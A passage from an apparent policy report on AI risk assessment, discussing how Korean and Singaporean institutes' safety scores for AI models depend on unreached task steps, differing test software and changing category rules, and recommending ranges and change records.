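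This affected one of the report's main figures. In Korea's runs of its own tasks, model C met 80.2 per cent of the safety criteria that applied, but 67 of the 350 criteria did not apply because the model never reached the relevant steps. Its score would have been 84 per cent if it had reached those steps and handled them all safely, and 65 per cent if it had failed them all.

The institute could partly fix this omission by labelling each entry as based on a documented incident, a test, expert judgement or only an imagined scenario. To show the size of the uncertainty, it would also have to publish ranges alongside its scores. If the ranges for two risks overlap almost completely, the evidence doesn't support a ranking, and a single number for each would hide that. An official who must choose between the two may still find wide ranges unhelpful. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can create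 a false sense of precision when officials use them to compare different fields or divide resources.

Discrimination and other harms to people's rights are hard to quantify, even as a range, so it may be more honest to explain them in writing than to give a number.

### Changes between editions

If one edition of a map has 20 entries for autonomous AI and the next has 40, the danger may have grown, or the institute may have searched more widely, split old entries in two or changed its rule for what counts as autonomous. Dating every entry would show when each was added, but not why the total had changed.

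Scores can also change when the models stay the same. Model B completed 58.3 per cent of runs of Singapore's tasks without a mistake with Singapore's software but only 35 per cent with Korea's, even though both institutes had agreed on the tasks and criteria. If one institute had rebuilt its software between two editions, a reader could easily have mistaken this 23-point difference for a decline in the model.

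The remedy is mostly good record-keeping and doesn't require a causal model. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that organisations state the scope, assumptions and methods behind their lists of risks and keep a history of changes. When an institute changes a rule, it could also sort the old entries once under both versions to show how much of the difference comes from the rule.

Freezing the categories would make comparison easier, but the drawback would outweigh that benefit. The Korean and Singaporean institutes found two of their five kinds of failure only after reading the results, and a frozen scheme would have had no category for either.
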